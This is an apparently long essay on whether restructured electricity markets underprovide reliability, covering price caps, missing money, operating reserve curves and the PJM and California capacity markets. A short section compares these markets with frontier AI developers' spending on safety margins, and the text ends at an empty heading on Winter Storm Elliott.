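# Do Competitive Markets Underprovide Reliability? Lessons from Electricity Restructuring for Frontier AI

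## Restructured electricity markets and the meaning of reliability

Electricity restructuring, often called deregulation, replaced regulated utilities that owned everything from the power plant to the customer's meter with competing generators and, in some places, competing retailers. It began in the United States in the 1990s. A power system needs spare plants that may run for only a few hours a year, or not at all in a mild year. A monopoly could build those plants and spread the cost over everyone's bills. Economists and engineers still argue about whether competing firms will pay for plants that customers rarely need.

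Joskow and Tirole, in *Reliability and Competitive Electricity Markets*, point out that the new markets combined prices with many non-market rules, including caps on spot prices (the prices for immediate delivery), compulsory reserves, and procedures for cutting customers off when power runs short. Many of these rules came directly from the monopoly era. Their defenders cite market imperfections and the physics of the network, and much of the argument is about the extent to which these reasons justify the rules.

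### The regulated utility and its surplus

In the mid-1990s, most Americans bought electricity from a single local company. Investor-owned utilities accounted for more than 75% of the electricity sold to customers, according to *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 2015). Such a utility generated the power, moved it over high-voltage lines (transmission), delivered it over local wires (distribution) and handled retailing, which means procuring power, setting rates and sending bills. It held a monopoly in its territory. In exchange, it had to serve every customer there and, as Klass and Owen explain in *Allocating Electricity*, keep enough capacity to meet peak demand without blackouts.

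A state commission set prices that let the utility recover its prudent operating costs and earn a regulated percentage return on the capital it had invested. Every new power plant therefore increased the capital on which the company earned its profit. The utility and the commission forecast demand together and agreed on what the area needed. After that, only extreme cost overruns or gross negligence put the company's money at risk, according to *The Economics of Electricity Reliability* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Mansur, 2023). A utility that built too much therefore lost very little. Averch and Johnson gave the theoretical version of this argument in 1962, and Joskow added in 1974 that much depends on how commissions apply the rules in practice. Where the rules did encourage overbuilding, customers got a dependable supply at an inflated price.

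By the early 1990s much of the country had far more generating capacity than it used. Idle plants raise the average cost of power, because the same capital costs are spread over fewer sales. They also lower the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, because a cheap plant is usually available to produce it. Regulated prices followed average cost and market prices would follow marginal cost, so large industrial customers could see that they would save money by buying wholesale. Borenstein and Bushnell argue that this chance to avoid paying for past investment drove the politics of restructuring more than hopes of efficiency did. Customers mostly did not avoid it, because the restructuring states let utilities recover all or nearly all of their "stranded" investment, meaning plants worth less in a market than on the company's books, through transition charges on customers.

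### What the states changed

Congress helped make restructuring possible with the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which opened transmission lines to power plants that utilities did not own. States then began to restructure their electricity markets, starting with California in 1996 (Wolfram 2003). Nearly half the states passed restructuring laws, but fewer put them into effect.

Restructuring introduced competition in generation but not in the wires, since a second set of lines down the same street is mostly waste. According to *Electricity Restructuring*, a review of the first ten years, reformers had noticed that an efficient power plant was now small enough, relative to the market, for several owners to compete. In many regions, utilities had to sell their plants or run them as separate businesses at market prices. New owners could enter freely, and no commission guaranteed them a return. Independent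 producers generated 1.6% of US electricity in 1997, 25% in 2002 and just under 35% in 2012. Some states also let customers choose a retail supplier, a company that buys wholesale power and sells it to consumers (US documents use the term load-serving entity).

In 2000 and 2001, wholesale prices in California's new market soared while its two largest utilities could not raise their retail rates, and one of them, Pacific Gas & Electric, went bankrupt. Hardly any state restructured further after 2002, so the country still has a mix of restructured and traditionally regulated markets. Borenstein and colleagues calculate that in 2021 about 69% of US electricity reached customers in regions with an organised wholesale market, and about 44% reached customers in markets with significant retail competition.

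Competition made some plants more dependable. Davis and Wolfram (2012), as summarised by Borenstein and Bushnell, compared nuclear plants that utilities had sold to independent owners with plants that stayed under regulation. Between 1998 and 2010, output at the sold plants rose 10% relative to the regulated ones. Independent owners have an incentive to keep a nuclear plant online because it costs little to run once built and each extra hour earns them money. A plant held in reserve for a once-in-a-decade peak in demand lacks this incentive because it has no such extra hours to sell.

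### Who does what now

In a restructured region, generators sell power at market prices and must cover their costs from what they earn. A system operator runs the auctions that set wholesale prices, balances supply and demand by telling generators from minute to minute to raise or lower their output, and pays some generators to stand by. American system operators are non-profit companies that own no power plants or lines and have no retail customers, so they can deal impartially with the firms that do. Retail suppliers buy power under contract or at the spot price, and most own no physical equipment. The local utility still owns the distribution wires and delivers power to every household, whichever supplier the household uses.

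Restructured electricity markets are still regulated. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the wholesale markets and the system operators. States regulate local distribution and, as the National Governors Association's *Electricity Markets* explains, set the rules for retail sales. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body under FERC's supervision, writes and enforces technical reliability standards.

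State and regional bodies still forecast demand, but since generation opened to competition, no single organisation has had the old utility's duty to build enough capacity to meet the forecast.

### Why prices do not simply clear the shortage

Storing electricity is very costly, even for seconds, so generators must produce it at almost the moment customers use it. When supply and demand drift apart, the grid's voltage and frequency leave the range that equipment can tolerate, and protective devices disconnect generators before they are damaged. Each disconnection reduces supply further, which worsens the deviation and disconnects more generators. A local shortfall can thus grow into network collapse, an uncontrolled cascade that cuts off even working power plants, as happened across north-eastern North America in 2003. To prevent this, the system operator can order rolling blackouts, which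 disconnect some customers in turn, in a controlled way, so that the rest of the grid keeps running.

In most markets a rising price would do this, but retail electricity customers almost never see the wholesale price. On a day of high demand, the wholesale price can be ten times higher in the tightest hour than in slack hours, while a household pays a rate its supplier set months earlier and can use as much as it likes at that rate. This was partly because virtually every household meter in the 1990s recorded only a running total, so a supplier could not charge more for a hot afternoon than for a cool night. Suppliers also had little reason to push for better meters, because the accounting rules assigned their customers a standard pattern of use, whatever the customers actually did.

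Retail electricity suppliers do not compete on reliability. If one of them buys too little power, its customers keep their service because the system operator draws on reserves and charges everybody for them. If there is still a shortage, the operator typically orders blackouts of whole neighbourhoods at random, so next-door households with different suppliers lose power together. A supplier that paid for extra capacity would share the benefit with its rivals, and one that bought too little would share the damage. Borenstein and colleagues describe shortages under these rules as a "public bad". They think the rules could change, because smart meters make it possible to work out afterwards which supplier was short and to fine it. The problem may therefore be partly due to old metering as well as physics. They still expect suppliers to share responsibility for short-term reserves for the foreseeable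 future.

### Adequacy, security and the one-in-ten standard

Engineers divide reliability into two properties. Resource adequacy means having enough generating capacity to meet demand in nearly all conditions, and NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2009) includes reasonably expected breakdowns among those conditions. Operational security is a grid's ability to survive sudden faults without collapsing. Even a grid with plenty of plants can collapse after a few lines fail. When there are too few plants to meet demand, operators can use rolling blackouts to keep the grid from collapsing. Most economists who study electricity accept that market forces alone would handle second-by-second balancing badly. They agree much less about long-run investment in capacity, so the dispute over markets is mostly about adequacy.

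Planners measure adequacy by the reserve margin, which is capacity beyond expected peak demand as a percentage of that peak. A region that expects a peak of 40,000 megawatts and has 46,000 megawatts available has a reserve margin of 15%. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) gives a target of 13.75% for the main Texas grid and of 18.6% to 26.3% for PJM, the system operator for an area from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois. These figures are hard to compare because regions calculate reserve margins differently. The Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements* attributes differences of more than five percentage points in reserve margins to definitions and accounting alone.

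Most of these targets are based on the one-in-ten standard, which allows one supply shortage event, or one day of shortage, in ten years. In *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011) traced the standard to engineering articles from the 1940s and found no justification for it except that it roughly matched what customers were used to. It nevertheless has legal standing in places. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011) requires planners in one large region to assess their capacity against it every year.

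The standard can mean one event in ten years, or 0.1 events a year. It can also mean 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, which would usually involve several events. Carden and colleagues simulated a 40,000-megawatt system under both readings and found that the first required a reserve margin of 14.5% and the second only 10%. The average customer hardly notices the difference, losing about seven minutes of power a year under the looser reading and about one minute under the stricter one if a shortage cuts off 5% of demand at a time. Faults in local distribution cause some 150 minutes of outages a year. Carden and colleagues argue that the stricter margin can still be worth billions of dollars, mainly as insurance against having to buy emergency power at extreme prices.

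How much capacity is worth having depends on the value of lost load, which is what consumers lose when a unit of electricity they wanted does not arrive, in dollars per megawatt-hour. (An American home uses roughly one megawatt-hour a month.) Call this value V. Let C be the yearly cost of one more megawatt of capacity, and H the number of hours a year in which the system runs short. The extra megawatt delivers H megawatt-hours that customers would otherwise have lost, so it pays for itself as long as V × H is greater than C. The best place to stop building is where

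V × H = C.

The rule can also be used to calculate the value that a reliability standard implies. Borenstein and colleagues report that Cramton and Stoft did this in 2006 for the one-in-ten standard, using a capacity cost of $80,000 per megawatt-year, and got $267,000 per megawatt-hour. That is over a thousand times the average retail price, and at that price running a home's central air conditioning would cost more than $1,000 an hour. That value corresponds to about 0.3 hours of shortage a year, which is also what Carden and colleagues found for one event in ten years. With 2.4 hours of shortage a year, the same calculation gives about $33,000 per megawatt-hour.

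Most estimates of the value of lost load are far below $267,000, although the risk that a shortage sets off cascading outages complicates the comparison. Any single figure is crude, since the loss depends on the weather, how much warning people get and how long the power stays off. Even so, the gap matters because a market can miss the one-in-ten standard and still provide as much reliability as its customers would choose to buy. A shortfall against the standard therefore does not by itself prove that competition underprovides reliability.

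### How often the power fails

From 2015 to 2020 the average US customer lost power 1.34 times a year, for a total of 5.67 hours. Faults in local distribution, such as a branch falling on a line, caused 87% of that time. Transmission failures and supply shortages together caused the rest, roughly 44 minutes a year. Storms affect the total far more than generating capacity does. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) reports an average of 11 hours for 2024, with 80% of it due to major events. Excluding such events, the average stays near two hours a year.

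Averages are a poor guide to rare shortages, though, because a supply failure adds a great deal to one year's outages and almost nothing to most others. Borenstein and colleagues list thirty of the largest US disturbances from 2002 to 2021. Most are hurricanes or other bad weather, and only one, in Texas in 2011, is labeled "generation inadequacy". Winter Storm Uri does not carry that label, but it left Texas without enough working power plants in 2021 and ranks second on the list by power lost, behind the 2003 collapse.

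### Three ways of securing capacity

American regions pay for adequacy in three ways. In the first, which serves about a third of US demand, a regulated utility and its commission still plan together, and customers cover the cost. The second is the energy-only market, which pays generators for energy and short-term reserves but not for having capacity. Investors build if they expect high enough prices in the hours when power is scarce. Of the seven US system operators, only the one in Texas relies on this model.

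The other six combine competitive wholesale markets with a capacity requirement. Either the system operator buys capacity centrally to meet the forecast need, or each retail supplier must secure its own share. One argument for capacity payments is "missing money", the revenue shortfall that results when price caps limit what generators earn in hours of scarcity.

Borenstein and colleagues find that companies built significant new capacity under all three. This rules out the fear that nobody would build in restructured markets without a guaranteed return. But their evidence is the construction dates of plants still operating in 2021, which cannot show whether any region built the right amount or paid a fair price for it.

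### Reliability and safety margins in AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's product reliability is whether its AI service is available and does its task correctly for the paying customer. Its safety margin is the testing, safeguards, containment and delay that it adds, beyond what ordinary use requires, to protect against rare and severe harm. A developer can provide a lot of one and little of the other. Similarly, competition led nuclear plants to run for more hours but did not settle who pays for spare plants. Electricity is a useful test case because its economists have had to explain exactly why a competing firm might underinvest in protection that it seldom needs. Their explanations depend on particular facts about prices, contracts and shared networks, and we can check whether similar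 facts hold in the AI industry.

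## How price caps create missing money

Some power plants have to earn all their revenue in a few hours a year. In New England in 2001, 55% of generating capacity produced 93% of the electricity and the other 45% produced about 7%, according to Joskow's *Competitive Electricity Markets and Investment in New Generating Capacity* (2006). Owners in a restructured market have to recover the cost of their plants from what they sell, so the owner of a plant that runs only at peak demand has to charge a very high price for the little electricity it produces.

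### Peak-load pricing

The theory of how this can work goes back to the economist Marcel Boiteux in 1949. Most of the time a grid has spare capacity, and competition keeps the wholesale price near the running cost (mostly fuel) of the most expensive plant in use. Plants that are cheaper to run earn a margin. In a few hours a year, every available plant is running and customers still want more, so the price has to rise until some of them would rather do without. The price then depends on the value of lost load and hardly at all on fuel costs. Peaking plants, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, recover most or all of their construction cost in those hours.

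*Capacity Payments in Imperfect Electricity Markets* (Joskow, 2007) illustrates this with a hypothetical grid that has a peak demand of 22,000 megawatts and whose customers lose $4,000 for every megawatt-hour they go without.

| Plant | Capital cost, $ per MW-year | Running cost, $ per MWh | Hours a year it should run | Share of capital cost earned in scarcity hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 240,000 | 20 | more than 5,333 | 33% |
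| Intermediate | 160,000 | 35 | 1,778 to 5,333 | 50% |
| Peaking | 80,000 | 80 | 20 to 1,778 | 100% |

The running hours come from comparing costs. Per megawatt, a peaking plant costs $80,000 a year less to own than an intermediate plant but $45 more per hour to run, so it is cheaper for demand that lasts less than 80,000 ÷ 45, or about 1,778 hours a year. Paying customers $4,000 per megawatt-hour to switch off costs $3,920 more than running a peaking plant but avoids the $80,000 annual cost of owning one, so it is cheaper for demand that lasts less than 80,000 ÷ 3,920, or about 20 hours a year.

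The cheapest version of this grid runs short for about 20 hours every year, and in those hours the price jumps from $80 to $4,000. Each megawatt running then earns about $80,000 more than it would have at $80. That extra revenue covers the whole capital cost of a peaking plant, half that of an intermediate plant and a third that of a base-load plant. All three, including the base-load plant that runs all year, exactly break even with this revenue and would lose money without it.

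### When competition reaches the right amount

Joskow and Tirole asked when a real market would arrive at such a result by itself. They compared competing generators and retail suppliers with a well-informed planner who has one handicap: some customers have old meters and cannot react to the hourly price. The best the planner can do under that handicap is what they call the second-best optimum. They prove that competition can reach it if five things hold:

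- The wholesale price at each moment reflects what one more unit of generation is worth to society.
- When power runs short, the operator disconnects customers in an orderly way and uses every plant that works.
- Each retail supplier pays the real-time price for what its own customers use.
- Customers who can respond to the price never lose power, and the suppliers of everyone else can choose in advance the price at which their customers go off.
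- All customers have the same pattern of use over the year and differ only in size.

Retail suppliers compete by offering packages of a fixed fee, a price per unit and a rule for interruptions. Competition pushes them towards the package that leaves supplier and customer jointly best off at wholesale prices. If wholesale prices are right, the planner would pick the same package. Generators build until the margin they expect from high prices just covers the cost of another megawatt. Some rolling blackouts can still occur, because interrupting people by agreement is sometimes cheaper than building a plant for them.

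In this model, a capacity obligation is not justified just because customers ignore the price. Something else must also go wrong, such as a wholesale price that cannot rise to its proper level. The common explanation that electricity markets underinvest because households do not see the price is therefore incomplete in this model.

Joskow and Tirole call their assumptions very strong, and real grids violate most of them. American system operators usually disconnect whole neighbourhoods, and accounting rules long obscured how much electricity each supplier's customers were using.

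Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft (2013) argue in *Capacity Market Fundamentals* that the root problem is unresponsive customers, not price caps. Suppose a large plant has broken down on a hot day, and the average customer loses $10,000 for each megawatt-hour not delivered. A few customers watch the price, and the last of them to cut back would pay up to $20,000, so supply and demand can balance at that price. Customers who don't watch the price then pay twice what the power is worth to them on average, and generators have a reason to build too much. If demand rises a little further, no price can balance supply and demand.

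I don't think the two accounts are far apart. In Joskow and Tirole's benchmark, contracts between suppliers and customers set the value of staying connected. Nobody can honour these contracts if the operator can only cut off whole districts. Somebody then has to set the price during a blackout, and the best choice is the average value of lost load. An efficient electricity market therefore has a price cap too, and the harm comes from setting the cap far below that value.

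### What a low cap takes away

In an example by Cramton and colleagues, a peaking plant costs $80,000 per megawatt-year to own, and the value of lost load is $20,000 per megawatt-hour. If fuel costs $100 per megawatt-hour and the price rises to $20,000 in a shortage, the plant earns $19,900 per megawatt above its fuel cost in each scarcity hour and recovers its ownership cost in about 4 hours a year. Four hours is also the efficient amount of shortage, which is the ownership cost divided by the value of lost load (C ÷ V, or 80,000 ÷ 20,000).

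With a price cap of $1,000, the limit in most organised American markets when Joskow wrote, each scarcity hour brings in $900, and the plant needs 89 of them to break even. If the grid has only the efficient 4 hours, the owner collects $3,600 and falls $76,400 short. This missing money comes to $209 per megawatt per day.

Companies still build under a cap, but they stop sooner, once shortages are just frequent enough for the capped price to cover the cost of the plants. In Joskow's hypothetical grid, a $500 cap leads to nearly 200 hours of rolling blackouts a year, when 20 hours of scarcity would be efficient. An $80 cap, equal to the running cost of the peaking plant, is worse because no number of hours can cover the plant's capital cost. To keep the efficient set of plants in business under that cap, generators would need another $1.76 billion a year, 30% more than they would earn.

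Joskow and Tirole give the payment that would fill the gap:

capacity price = frequency of peak × (efficient price − cap).

At the efficient price, the plant exactly recovers its costs over 4 hours. That price is $100 + 80,000 ÷ 4, or $20,100, so the capacity price is 4 × (20,100 − 1,000), or $76,400. The cost of fuel drops out because the plant burns the same fuel with or without the cap, so the same payment suits every kind of plant. A nuclear plant running through those 4 hours also loses $19,100 an hour to the cap, so it has to be eligible for the payment too.

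The cost of capacity also has to be charged on use at the peak, because customers who pay only $1,000 at the peak will use too much. Spreading $76,400 over 4 hours adds $19,100 to the capped price and brings it back to $20,100. Retail suppliers will not pay this cost voluntarily, since their rivals would share the benefit.

Missing money causes underprovision only when buyers would pay a very high price during a shortage and a rule or practice keeps the price from rising that far. Nothing similar limits what a frontier developer can charge for a more reliable AI service, so missing money is unlikely to explain any shortfall in AI reliability.

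### Why regulators cap prices anyway

Regulators usually cap prices to limit market power. When the grid needs nearly every plant and few customers respond to the price, a company can gain by switching off some of its capacity. In one example from Cramton and colleagues, a company has 1,000 megawatts that cost $50 per megawatt-hour to run, and the price is $350. Withholding 100 megawatts raises the price to $3,050 and the company's hourly profit from $300,000 to $2.7 million.

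Owners can therefore create false scarcity most easily in the same hours when high prices reflect real scarcity. Joskow concludes that a single cap will almost inevitably cut off some legitimate scarcity prices and may still miss overcharging at other times.

Wholesale prices soared in California in 2000 and 2001, and federal investigators later concluded that traders had manipulated the market. Joskow's 2006 paper calls it erroneous to read the episode as a shortage of power plants. The state's price cap was $250 in 2000 and again in 2006, when Cramton and Stoft wrote *The Convergence of Market Designs for Adequate Generating Capacity* (2006) for its Electricity Oversight Board. A cap that low protects customers from a repeat, but it leaves the peaking plant in the example above with $150 an hour, so the plant would need 533 hours of scarcity a year to break even.

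Regulators are also tempted to cap prices for a reason unrelated to market power. Once a company has built a plant, it will keep running it as long as the price covers its fuel. A regulator can therefore announce a cap after the plant is built and save customers a lot of money without losing any electricity that year. Joskow and Tirole describe this as a hold-up. Companies that expect it do not build unless someone first signs a contract that covers their investment.

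The threat of hold-up is serious because so much of the revenue arrives in so few hours. Joskow shares this concern, although he does not think that volatile prices alone deter investors, who put money into oil and gas all the time. Even a sincere promise to let prices rise may not help much, because investors can reasonably doubt that the policy would last through the first week of shortages. Electricity that normally sells for $40 per megawatt-hour would have to reach $20,000 based on a committee's estimate of what a blackout costs.

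### One cap for many different hours

The formula above works neatly because the example has only one kind of scarcity hour. Suppose instead that the efficient price is $500 in 40 mildly tight hours of the year, $2,000 in 20 tighter hours and $10,000 in the 4 tightest, and that generators could raise the price in all of them.

A cap of $500 protects customers in every hour. To replace the revenue that an ordinary plant loses, the capacity price has to be 20 × $1,500 plus 4 × $9,500, or $68,000. A factory that will switch off for $3,000 per megawatt-hour should do so only in the 4 tightest hours. The cap costs the factory $38,000, but the capacity payment gives it $68,000, so the market attracts too much of this last-resort capacity. Raising the cap to $2,000 corrects the payments, because the plant and the factory each lose $32,000 and receive $32,000. However, it also lets generators charge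 up to $2,000 in the 40 hours when the price should be $500.

Joskow and Tirole prove more generally that a price cap and a capacity price, as two instruments, can correct at most two distorted prices, and real grids have many. A separate capacity price for each kind of hour would solve the problem in theory, but they worry about the cost of running so many markets and about market power in each.

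Generators with market power can also use it to raise the capacity payment. If they decide how much capacity to offer, they can hold back capacity contracts just as they would have held back electricity. Joskow and Tirole show that, when all customers respond to prices, the cap then has no effect because customers still pay the monopoly price, partly through the capacity payment. To prevent this, a regulator has to fix either the price or the quantity of capacity, and capacity markets generally fix the quantity.

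### Letting the price rise as reserves shrink

Price caps explain only part of the missing money, so regulators can't solve the problem just by raising them. Joskow examined six years of American wholesale prices and found that the caps were rarely binding, with prices staying below them even in most scarcity hours. He attributes more of the problem to what system operators do when capacity runs short. Before disconnecting anyone, for example, an operator will typically cut the grid's voltage by 5%. This imposes costs on everyone, because lights dim and motors run less efficiently, but it also reduces demand and so lowers the price when it should be high. Operators also sign private deals with particular plants and run them outside the auction, which lowers the price that other plants receive.

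William Hogan (2005), in *On an "Energy Only" Electricity Market Design for Resource Adequacy*, proposed a way to include these costs in the price. He starts with operating reserves, the plants that stand by to replace one that fails. An operator who runs short of power lets the reserves run down before disconnecting customers. As reserves fall, a blackout becomes more likely. Under the usual rules, the price still equals the highest offer from any running generator, and those offers are capped. The grid can therefore lose half its reserves while the price stays near the cost of fuel.

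Hogan proposes that the operator publish a price for each level of reserves, known as an operating reserve demand curve. In his illustration, the operator wants reserves of 7% above demand, and an extra megawatt beyond that is worth nothing. At 3%, the operator would rather disconnect customers than let reserves fall further, so an extra megawatt is worth the full value of lost load, which Hogan sets at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. Between those levels, an extra megawatt is worth the lost load it is expected to prevent multiplied by that value, so one expected to prevent 0.2 megawatt-hours of blackout is worth $2,000. Generators can sell either energy or reserves, so the price of energy rises along with the price of reserves. In Hogan's example of a day when supply is tight, energy is priced at $7,000 per megawatt-hour and nobody is disconnected.

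Generators would then earn the missing money over many hours of thin reserves instead of a few hours of blackout. Customers need not face these prices directly, because their suppliers can buy ahead on long contracts. Hogan favors this approach mainly because investors keep both the decisions and the risk, whereas capacity requirements return the decisions to planners and the risk to customers who have no choice about paying. He argues that if planners could easily tell which plants to build, there would have been no need to restructure.

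Cramton and Stoft accept that the curve would restore the missing money, but they argue that it still involves planning, because administrators choose its parameters, which could control some $4 billion a year on a 50,000-megawatt grid. They also doubt that anyone could use the curve to steer investment, because eighteen years of data from New England showed no relationship between the amount of capacity and the spot price of energy. A regulator who sets the curve can therefore hardly know how much capacity it will bring, and could more easily hit a requirement stated in megawatts.

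Both objections seem right, but neither is a reason to reject the curve. Someone has to put a value on reliability under either system, as Hogan concedes. The curve has the advantage of rewarding plants when power is scarce. But it depends on regulators keeping their promise, and a regulator who might hold up investors with a cap can do the same by flattening the curve. Texas later adopted a curve of this kind.

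### How much money is missing

In 2006 Cramton and Stoft reported an estimate that missing money in New England exceeded $2 billion a year. At the target level of capacity, a peaking plant there could expect to recover perhaps a quarter of its fixed costs. Hogan cites federal estimates from 2005 that a new peaking plant needed $65,000 per megawatt-year and fell short by half or more of that amount.

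Ten years later, Wilson (2016) argued in *"Missing Money" Revisited* that the flaws behind these figures had largely gone. More customers were paid to cut back when capacity was tight, and new rules let prices rise during shortages. He pointed to PJM, where capacity prices had stayed well below the official estimate of the price a new plant needs. Developers still built gas-fired plants, and the region bought about 4% more capacity than its target. He concluded that the official estimate was probably far too high.

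Wilson was writing for the American Public Power Association, whose members are community-owned utilities with an interest in paying less for capacity. He could still be right about the cost of a new plant. But the companies that built plants in PJM received capacity payments as well as energy revenue, so their decisions do not show that energy revenue alone would have been enough. By PJM's figures, capacity payments had to supply 77% of the revenue a new plant required.

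Michael Hogan (2016), in *Hitting the Mark on Missing Money*, a paper for the Regulatory Assistance Project, observed that low prices usually result from having too many power plants. Europe and North America had both built up large surpluses. In a surplus, scarcity hours nearly disappear and owners earn little, as they should. The missing money they report is often the difference between what their plants are worth and what they would like them to be worth.

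This warning is fair, because missing money is a revenue shortfall at the right level of capacity, and a plant's losses in a glut are weak evidence of it. The absence of blackouts in a glut also does not show that prices would rise far enough once the surplus was gone.

Where money really is missing, Michael Hogan would first fix the faults in energy pricing, add something like William Hogan's reserve curve in the meantime, and treat capacity payments as the third-best option. He argues that a flat payment can replace the right amount of money and still reward the wrong things. Large price swings between hours pay for batteries and for factories that can shift their work to the night, but capacity payments leave those swings suppressed.

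*Dynamic Storage Operation Under Uncertainty and the Reliability Externality* (Shen, Ilic and Parsons, 2026) examines batteries. A battery owner who is unsure about tomorrow's demand has an incentive to keep some charge in case of a shortage, but that incentive weakens if the price in a shortage is too low. Shen, Ilic and Parsons argue that standard capacity payments cannot restore it. However, they did not find a significant effect on investment in storage in their model, so for now the argument about investment rests on theory.

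### Whether the one-in-ten standard asks for too much

All these estimates depend on a target that may itself be wrong. The one-in-ten standard counts shortage events but does not measure their cost. Newell (2010), in *Midwest ISO's Resource Adequacy Construct*, found that neither the system operator for much of the Midwest nor the regional reliability bodies had properly checked whether the standard was economically efficient. Wilson adds that the standard depends on a distinction between customers who choose to switch off and those who have no choice. If the price in a shortage is already close to the value of lost load, the two groups lose about the same amount, yet only involuntary cuts count against the standard.

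The amount of money that appears to be missing depends on the reliability target. For the same $80,000 peaking plant, the efficient target is 4 hours of shortage a year, while the two readings of the one-in-ten standard allow 2.4 hours and 0.3 hours. Each target implies a value of lost load, given here per kilowatt-hour.

| Hours of shortage a year | Implied value of lost load, $ per kWh | Plant's shortfall if the price reaches $20,000 per MWh | Plant's shortfall under a $1,000 cap |
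|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | $400 | $76,400 |
| 2.4 | 33 | $32,240 | $77,840 |
| 0.3 | 267 | $74,030 | $79,730 |

With 4 hours of shortage, the cap accounts for nearly the whole gap. With 0.3 hours, the plant is $74,030 short even though the price rises to $20,000, because it can almost never charge that price. That shortfall comes from the engineers' target rather than from a cap, since the target calls for more capacity than customers who value lost load at $20 per kilowatt-hour would pay for. Joskow likewise suspects that reserve margins in the Northeast are much higher than consumers want, and he recommends re-examining the reliability rules.

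Even if the stricter reading is a mistake, it is not a very expensive one. On the system that Carden and colleagues simulated, it requires another 1,800 megawatts, which costs $144 million a year at $80,000 per megawatt. Cramton and colleagues estimate the difference at perhaps less than 1% of the cost of electricity, since spare peaking plants are cheap to build and burn almost no fuel. A regulator who is unsure what a blackout costs, or who fears that a shortage could turn into something worse, might reasonably pay the extra cost.

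## Capacity markets

A capacity market pays the owners of power plants in advance for being available in a future period, whether or not anyone needs the power. PJM, the system operator for 67 million people in 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, has run one since 2007. The payment is supposed to replace the missing money. PJM's capacity price rose more than ninefold between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26. In its two latest auctions, PJM still could not buy enough capacity to meet its reliability target.

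### How the auction works

PJM begins with a forecast of peak demand for the delivery year, which runs from June to May. For 2028/29 the forecast was about 166,000 megawatts (MW). PJM calculated that meeting the one-in-ten standard would take about 199,000 MW of plants, a reserve margin of 20%.

Some of those plants will be broken, frozen or in the dark when demand peaks, so PJM credits most of them with less than their rated output. Capacity accreditation is the rule that decides how many reliable megawatts a plant is credited with. On average, plants received credit for about 78% of their rating. The calculation in PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) amounts to

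reliability requirement = forecast peak × (1 + reserve margin) × average accreditation,

which for 2028/29 comes to about 156,000 accredited megawatts. Every extra 1,000 MW in the forecast adds about 940 MW to the requirement, even if the customers behind it never turn up.

Households and factories do not bid for capacity, so PJM draws the demand curve itself. It positions the curve using the reliability requirement and an estimate of a new plant's missing money, which is the yearly cost of building and owning the plant less the profit it can expect from selling energy. For the 2025/26 auction, PJM (2024) lowered this estimate from $293 to $229 per megawatt of capacity per day. The curve slopes downward, so PJM pays more when capacity is short and buys some surplus when it is cheap. If PJM bought a fixed quantity instead, one plant more or less could swing the price between the maximum and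 almost nothing, and a company with several plants could profit greatly by keeping one out of the auction.

Owners then offer their accredited megawatts at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets the curve and pays every accepted plant the same price per megawatt, except that the price can be higher in a zone that cannot import enough power over its transmission lines. PJM normally holds the main auction more than three years before the capacity is needed, which gives winners time to build. Smaller auctions later let it buy more capacity or sell back what it no longer needs.

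Most existing plants have to take part in PJM's capacity auctions. PJM tests whether it could meet its needs without any three of the suppliers. If it couldn't, PJM limits the prices existing plants may ask for. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the whole region failed this test in July 2026 and PJM applied the limits.

A plant that accepts the payment has to deliver when PJM declares an emergency. If it falls short, it pays a penalty for each missing megawatt-hour, and PJM passes the money to plants that delivered more than they owed.

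PJM recovers the cost of capacity from retail suppliers. Each supplier's bill depends on how much electricity its customers used in the five summer hours of highest demand (Liu 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW would account for about $12.3 million a year at $337.83 per megawatt-day, the maximum price in the next auction.

### The retail supplier's obligation in California

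California requires retail suppliers to contract for capacity themselves instead of holding a capacity auction. Since 2006, its utilities commission has required each supplier it oversees to show contracts for enough accredited capacity to cover its customers' forecast peak in each month, plus a reserve margin, which was 15% in 2020. A supplier that falls short pays a fine, and the system operator can buy any capacity still missing. PJM has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Utilities may leave its auction if they show that they have secured capacity for their customers, and for 2028/29 they committed about 10,900 MW this way.

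An obligation of this kind encourages suppliers to plan ahead, since they can sign ten-year contracts with plants that have not been built and keep the savings if they buy well. Because there is no single auction price, one bad year does not change the price of all the state's capacity at once. But a supplier whose customers can leave next year will hesitate to sign a ten-year contract, and a small supplier has little bargaining power against a large plant owner when capacity is scarce. Outsiders also find it harder to judge whether the price is fair.

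California and PJM divide responsibility for buying capacity differently, but in both a public body forecasts demand, sets the reserve margin and decides how much capacity to credit to each plant. If it credits plants with too much, blackouts can occur even when suppliers meet their obligations.

### Solar in August 2020

On August 14, 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States, California's system operator got through the late-afternoon peak in demand but ordered rolling blackouts at about 6:40 in the evening. Nearly half a million customers lost power, some for two and a half hours. The next evening the operator cut off about 320,000 more.

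The state's rules required suppliers to cover the hour of highest demand in each month. A solar farm earned one credit for the whole month, about 27% of its rated output in August, and suppliers could count that credit towards the peak. By seven in the evening the sun was nearly gone, but air conditioners were still running. The hardest hour to serve had become the one with the highest demand after subtracting solar and wind output, but the rules still based suppliers' obligations on total demand.

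Solar was only part of the problem. The system operator and two state agencies jointly investigated and identified three causes: heat beyond what planners had allowed for, planning that neglected the early evening, and day-ahead market practices that made supply look more adequate than it was, which led California to export power while it was running short. Some gas plants also failed.

California's commission has since changed the test. Since 2025, suppliers have had to show enough capacity for each of the 24 hours of the month's worst day, so a solar farm counts only during daylight. The commission also ordered suppliers to buy 11,500 MW of new resources, much of which turned out to be batteries. That order was an old-style planning decision, made in addition to the capacity obligation.

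### Gas plants in Winter Storm Elliott

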